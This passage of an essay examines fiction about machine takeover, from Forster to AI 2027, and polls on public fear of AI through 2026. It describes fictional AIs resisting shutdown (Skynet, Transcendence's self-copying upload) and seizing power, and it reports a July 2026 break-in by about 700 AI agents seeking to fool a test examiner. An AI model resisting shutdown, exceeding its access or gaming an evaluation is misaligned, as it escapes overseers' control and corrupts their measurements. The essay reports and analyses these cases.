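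E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence, reversed the difference in pace in "The Machine Stops" (1909). His Machine barely improves, while people change until they are so weak that they can scarcely walk. They live underground in separate rooms, where the Machine brings them food, music and conversation. Their weakness is partly deliberate, because the authorities examine babies at birth and kill those who promise to be strong, since a strong adult would be unhappy in a small room. Each engineer knows only a small part of the Machine, and Forster writes that there was "not one who understood the monster as a whole". When the apparatus that repairs the Machine breaks down, nobody can mend it, and the people underground die.

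The overtaking model gives a rough idea of how much such a decline would matter. In its first example, a machine with a hundredth of human capability caught up in 9.4 years. If people declined by 1% a year instead of improving by 1%, it would catch up in ln(100)/(0.5 + 0.01), or about 9.0 years, so human decline hardly changes when a fast-improving machine overtakes people. If the machine did not improve at all, people would still sink to its level after ln(100)/0.01, or about 460 years. Decline alone could therefore bring about the reversal only in very slow stories, such as Forster's. The practical danger of decline is that people can no longer manage when the machine fails.

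Campbell wrote a gentler version in "The Machine" (1935), which Taylor and Dorin summarise. On a distant planet, people build a thinking machine and set it to make better versions of itself. The resulting machine meets all their needs, and they spend their time on games and love affairs, grow stupid and uncivil, and worship it. The machine decides that it is bad for them and leaves the planet so that they will learn to look after themselves again. Its departure is not entirely kind, since the people have forgotten how to live without help. Still, the machine has all the power and uses it to give control back, which is a reminder that the fifth premise needs its own defence.

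### *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*

The two best-known stories of machine uprising contain little about how machines improve. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the American military puts a computer system, Skynet, in charge of its defences on 4 August 1997. It learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war in response. Skynet acts out of fear after people make the first hostile move, so the story is closer to a preventive war over a power shift than to the unprovoked hatred that many people remember.

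Skynet takes twenty-five days to become self-aware, then seems almost to stop improving. By 2029 it is losing a ground war to people with rifles. If its capability had doubled just once a year since 1997, it would be about four billion times greater by then (2³²). Instead, the films show an improved robot in each sequel.

*The Matrix* (1999) begins long after machines have defeated humans. The machines keep people asleep in pods, draw energy from their bodies and occupy their minds with a simulation of the late twentieth century. In the plot, the need for energy gives the machines a reason to keep people alive, but it makes no sense as physics. A body gives off no more energy than it takes in from food, so the machines would do better to burn the food.

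"The Second Renaissance", part of the animated collection *The Animatrix* (2003), tells how the war between humans and robots began. The conflict starts as a slave revolt, when a robot kills the owner who was about to destroy it. After violent reprisals, the surviving robots found a city. Their factories outcompete human ones, and human economies collapse. The robots ask to join the United Nations, but the human governments refuse, blockade the city and finally attack it. The war therefore comes from both mistreatment and economic divergence, and it breaks out after people reject roughly the kind of legal settlement that Salib and Goldstein recommend.

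### Stories from 2025 and 2026

Recent films have used AI that more closely resembles today's, though their plots are often old. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), a program called the Entity spreads lies through the world's networks and takes over one country's nuclear weapons after another. It resembles Colossus but is more mobile. *The Electric State* (2025) is set after a civil war between people and robots who wanted their freedom. In *Tron: Ares* (2025), a company brings computer programs into the physical world as soldiers, but they crumble after 29 minutes. Both the company and the program Ares want the code that would make the programs last, much as the robots of *R.U.R.* want Rossum's formula.

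In other stories, people hand authority to machines without first losing a war to them. In *Mercy* (2026), a detective has ninety minutes to prove his innocence to an AI judge. Ray Nayler's novel *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2025) imagines European countries that have replaced their prime ministers with AI.

The stories that take the difference in pace most seriously come from people who expect it. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and four colleagues, is a forecast in the form of a month-by-month story about a fictional American company. By September 2027 the company has 300,000 copies of a model that thinks about fifty times as fast as a person, so each copy does about a year's thinking every week. In one of the story's two endings, the company carries on, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and replaces the model with safer ones,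 and people survive, although a small group then has enormous power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They predict that the machine would win but not how, just as people can predict that a strong chess engine will win without predicting its moves.

### Why the gap stops growing

A story about a contest needs two sides that could each win. A chess match between Magnus Carlsen and an engine rated 700 points above him would have little suspense, and a war against a machine that improved every week would soon be just as one-sided. Film-makers therefore tend to let the machine get far enough ahead to be frightening and then stop it from improving, or give people some special advantage.

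| Film | What gives people a chance |
|---|---|
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | A reprogrammed Terminator protects them |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | One man can bend the rules of the simulation |
| *Transcendence* (2014) | A virus made from the machine's own source code |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | A second artificial mind joins the heroes |
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) | A pickpocket pulls out a drive at exactly the right instant |
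| *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) | The killer doll from the first film changes sides |
| *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026) | The hero travels back in time and tries again |

The time traveller in the last of these stories has already failed more than a hundred times. Someone with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts, but real people would get only one attempt.

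*Transcendence* shows most clearly how hard it is to have people defeat a fast-improving machine. A dying scientist, Will Caster, uploads his mind to a computer. He copies himself across the internet so that nobody can switch him off, makes a fortune on the stock market and spends it on research, all sensible steps for a machine trying to grow. A computer virus then defeats him. The critic Claire Evans complained in *Vice* that such an intelligence would long since have rewritten the code that the virus attacks. The film partly acknowledges this problem, because Caster knows about the virus and lets people win for the sake of his wife and a friend.

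Robert Heinlein had the opposite difficulty in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), where the superhuman computer Mike helps the Moon's colonists win their independence. Mike would have had enormous power over the new nation, however friendly he was. Heinlein avoided this problem by having Mike lose his personality in a bombardment near the end.

Bostrom named the general problem "good-story bias" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He argued that people judge which futures are plausible partly by the stories they know, and that those stories leave out whatever makes a dull plot. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct, with no warning and nothing to take its place. A takeover that people noticed only once it was over would also make a dull plot.

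Writers can let the gap keep growing if they don't build the story around a contest between humans and machines. Campbell and Dick let humanity lose, which may be easier in a magazine story than in an expensive film whose audience expects a victory. *Her* is a love story, so the suspense is about whether the couple will stay together. *AI 2027* builds its suspense around a meeting where a few people decide whether to keep using a model they no longer trust, because their decisions would matter much less afterward. The game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), based on Bostrom's example, puts the player on the machine's side, which makes exponential growth fun. The player starts with a simple paperclip business and, a few hours later, has disposed of humanity and is converting the universe into paperclips.

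Scholars have paid more attention to what fictional machines are like than to how they change. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and paired each hope they found with a fear. They paired the hope that AI will give its owners dominance with the fear of an uprising, and the hope of a life of ease with the fear of becoming obsolete. They argue that whether the hope or the fear comes true depends on whether humans stay in control. This explains why the same machine can be appealing in one chapter and frightening in the next, but it doesn't distinguish the fear of a slave revolt from the fear of an intelligence explosion.

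Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues (2022) worked with critics and science-fiction writers to classify 115 fictional AI systems by nine characteristics. They found four groups: humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. They then placed the systems on a map with one axis for intelligence and another for humanity. Such a map suits characters who stay much the same throughout a story, but Samantha in *Her* changes, so an arrow would show her better than a point.

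### Whether such stories are any use

Many AI researchers wish people would stop mentioning *The Terminator*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the BBC in 2019 that the films did not fit how researchers build AI or expect to build it. The BBC's reporter added that newspapers kept illustrating minor technical advances with pictures from the films. Bengio has since become one of the most prominent scientists to warn that people could lose control of AI, so someone can reject the films without thinking AI is safe.

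Critics also object to the motives the films give their machines. Skynet turns murderous almost as soon as it becomes self-aware, which implies that self-awareness is a reason to kill people. The physicist David Deutsch replies that a general intelligence would be self-aware simply because it could think about anything, including itself. Hawking addressed the same mistake with his anthill example, in which the danger requires no malice. A clever machine that wanted to kill everyone could also do it faster with a germ than with an army of metal skeletons. Someone who learned about AI from these films would watch for anger and might overlook a polite system that was steadily acquiring permissions.

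The philosopher Huw Price, who helped to found a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, thinks the kind of imagination that goes into fiction is likely to be extremely important for understanding how many different futures are possible. The early stories support him. Wright, Campbell and Dick all described machines that speed up their own progress by designing their successors. In 2018, Taylor and Dorin knew of no serious scientific investigation of self-designing machines. Eight years later, METR was measuring how much AI speeds up AI research inside a leading company. The three fiction writers had no evidence that this would happen, but they had followed the idea further than most scientists of their time.

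Price's defence is persuasive about what could happen but much weaker about how likely it is. Fiction can show that people might lose control through obedience, comfort or an old safeguard that no longer works, and readers can then look for those dangers in real systems. But the number of stories about a danger doesn't indicate how likely it is, because writers choose what will hold an audience. Taylor and Dorin suspect a gloomy bias even in their own survey. The writers it covers were mostly young white men who wrote mainly in English, and none of those who imagined a friendly alliance with machines seemed fully convinced that it would last.

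The good-story bias can also hide real events that would probably make poor film plots. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into a company, mainly to learn how to fool the examiner of a test they were taking. The examiner did not exist, and the agents could already have handed in the right answers.

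## Whether the stories shape public fear

When a reporter asked Ron Theusch about AI in October 2026, he brought up *The Terminator*. Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job. He could already picture them on the interstate day and night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The film may have made him more afraid, or it may only have given him a way to describe a fear that came from his work. Researchers can use surveys and experiments to partly distinguish between these explanations, but they first have to establish what people fear.

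### What people are afraid of

In the poll that prompted the interview, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers.

YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American citizens between 31 March and 2 April to compare more fears. Each person rated ten of fifteen possible results of AI, and all could also answer a separate question about whether AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

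| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| A decline of human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 80% |
| The replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| The creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Criminal activities | 39% | 69% |
| The end of the human race | 18% | 45% |

People worry about losing oversight of AI almost as much as they worry about deepfakes, and far more than they worry about extinction. This fear doesn't much resemble the plot of *The Terminator*, because oversight can decline without any machine rebelling, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

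Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same pattern among 2,051 adults earlier that month. If the fear came mainly from films about rebellious machines, more people would probably worry about autonomous AI than about misuse.

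The wording of a question makes a large difference. Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is a much weaker statement than YouGov's. Some of the difference may also come from the date, because warnings about AI were widely reported in September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 adults in mid-September, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. People are much less likely to raise the danger themselves. When researchers asked British adults to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, without suggesting any, only 9% mentioned AI, while 58% mentioned climate change.

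### Whether people fear the difference in pace

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In February 2026, 63% said so and 2% said it was advancing too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, 64% told the Associated Press and NORC that it was developing too fast. But neither poll included a question about whether machines are improving faster than people can, the comparison Butler and Hawking made. Someone can think AI is moving too fast for the law, schools or truck drivers without expecting it to overtake humanity.

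YouGov's spring survey comes closest to asking the missing question. It asked people to compare AI with professionals at 22 kinds of work, now and in ten years. The table gives the share who rated AI somewhat or much better.

| Work | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
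| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

The largest rise in the share was nine points, for medical diagnosis. Many people were unsure, but respondents did not appear to expect machines to pull ahead of people quickly. More than half of the same sample thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so eventually. Many Americans therefore seem to accept that machines will overtake people in general, but not that it will happen soon in any particular job. Their complaint about speed is probably that they have too little time to adapt.

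### Familiar stories and frequent viewers

The idea of machines gaining power over people is familiar. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked a nationally representative British sample of 1,078 people about four hopes and four fears for AI, including an uprising. The ideas people knew best were about automation, followed by AI becoming more powerful than humans. Only two of the eight, an easier life and a longer one, made people more excited than concerned. A quarter of the sample thought that AI meant robots, which may well be because of films. But the survey cannot show where the fear came from, because people would find an uprising alarming even if they had never seen one on screen.

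Researchers have also compared people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little. In a 2018 study of attitudes to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to the weapons. Young and Carpenter explain in Good Authority, a political science website, that campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots" and borrow images from popular culture.

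By contrast, *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016), by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, found that among 379 older adults, those who could remember more robots from films were less anxious about robots. The two results are compatible, because films also include lovable robots such as R2-D2, and dislike of a weapon is different from anxiety about a household helper. Neither comparison shows how the films affected their viewers. People who already distrust armed machines may enjoy films about them, and people who like gadgets may remember more film robots.

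### What happens when researchers choose the story

In an experiment within their study, Young and Carpenter reminded some respondents of popular culture before asking about autonomous weapons. The reminder increased opposition among people who had seen the most films about armed AI. This is good evidence that films can affect how their fans answer a question about real weapons. However, the researchers assigned only the reminder, not the years of viewing before it, so the result doesn't show that the films created the fear.

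A frightening name alone seems to have very little effect on public support for a campaign. Carpenter tested whether Americans were more likely to support a "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" than a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons, and the name made no difference. She concluded that campaigners were drawing on existing public concern rather than creating it.

Assigned stories can even make robots more welcome. For *Science Fiction Reduces the Eeriness of Android Robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel had some people read a science-fiction story before they met a humanlike robot. They found it less eerie than people who read a factual text or nothing at all. In another experiment, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role understood such robots more clearly afterwards than people who watched a different film, and those with a clearer understanding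 tended to feel more connected to the robots. Both experiments concern machines that a person might meet, and someone at ease with a robot in the room could still fear an AI that runs a power grid.

No experiment of this kind can measure the effect of a lifetime of stories. A film about killer robots may not change the views of someone who has already seen forty, so an experiment could show no effect even if the first forty had a large one. People without any exposure are also almost impossible to find, because memes, stock photographs and conversation spread the images to people who have never watched the films.

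### Whether Japan is different

Comparing countries is one way to study longer exposure. Japan is the usual example, because its best-known fictional robots are friendly. Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, has a robot child as its hero. Many writers have claimed that such stories made the Japanese less afraid of robots than Americans are.

Early surveys gave this claim little support. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) asked 467 people from seven countries a standard set of 14 questions about negative attitudes to robots. The Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half the participants came from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and the rest from universities, so they did not represent their countries. *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (Karl MacDorman and colleagues, 2009) compared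 staff at an American and a Japanese university, using a test of how quickly people pair words and images. Both groups associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans.

Later surveys about AI fit the claim better. In 2023 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 31 countries whether products and services that use AI made them nervous. About a quarter of respondents in Japan said they did, the lowest share in the survey, compared with nearly two-thirds in the United States. But *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude surveys, cites a study in which Japanese respondents opposed using AI to bring up children or care for people.

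The claim is therefore partly right about AI products but has much weaker support for robots, even though the stories that are supposed to explain it are about robots. Japanese respondents also tend to choose the middle of a scale more than Americans do, which can make them look calmer than they are. Japan has an ageing population and too few workers, so people have practical reasons to want helpful machines. South Korea shares some of these conditions, and when Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% of Americans. Comparing whole countries cannot separate the effect of stories such as *Astro Boy* from the effect of a labour shortage.

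### Fear after ChatGPT

If fear of AI came mainly from old films, it should have changed slowly, since people have been watching *The Terminator* since 1984. In 2016, 36% of the British public believed that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). By December 2025, 75% of 1,287 British adults surveyed by YouGov were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. The rise is probably real but smaller than these figures suggest, because people can be concerned about a danger without believing in it.

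Few surveys have asked the same question over many years, as Our World in Data points out, but Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. By August 2023 it was 52%. In those eight months, millions of people tried chatbots for the first time, and hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of American voters agreed with the statement when pollsters read it to them that July. New films about dangerous AI also came out that year, including *M3GAN* and a *Mission: Impossible* sequel, so the timing alone doesn't rule out fiction as a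 cause of the increase.

Experiments show that warnings about AI can increase fear of it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) had about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States read different kinds of headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, without making them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is more direct evidence about fear of extinction than any of the film experiments provide, though Hoes and Gilardi measured only what people thought right after reading.

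Fear hasn't simply followed progress in AI, however. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Three years later, the figure was 45%, although AI had become far more capable. Worry about work changed more. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. The films these adults saw as children hadn't changed, so looking for a first job in those years is a likelier explanation for such a fast rise.

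### Fear after the incidents of 2026

General opinion of AI hardly moved after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, although it was the kind of event that should have increased fear of machines escaping control. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March. The share who thought AI was developing too fast was also about the same in October as in February, though the wording differed slightly. A question about daily life may miss the effect of an attack on a company that most people had never heard of.

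Opinion can change quickly when AI affects people's own neighbourhoods. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares surveys of about 1,300 Americans, mostly the same people, in February–March and June–July. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. The second survey ended on 19 July, so it mostly reflects opinion before the break-in became widely known.

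Fear of extinction itself has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by September 2026. Both groups were exposed to the same films and incidents, so films and incidents alone can't explain the difference. President Trump had opposed slowing AI down, while Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and people often adopt the views of politicians they trust on new issues. It is unclear how much of the liberals' increase came after the July break-in, because the comparison has no figure from just before it.

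Films could still affect how people understand such incidents, even if they don't determine how many people are afraid. Researchers could test this by giving people the same news report about the July break-in with or without a reminder of *The Terminator*, much as Young and Carpenter did in their work on weapons.
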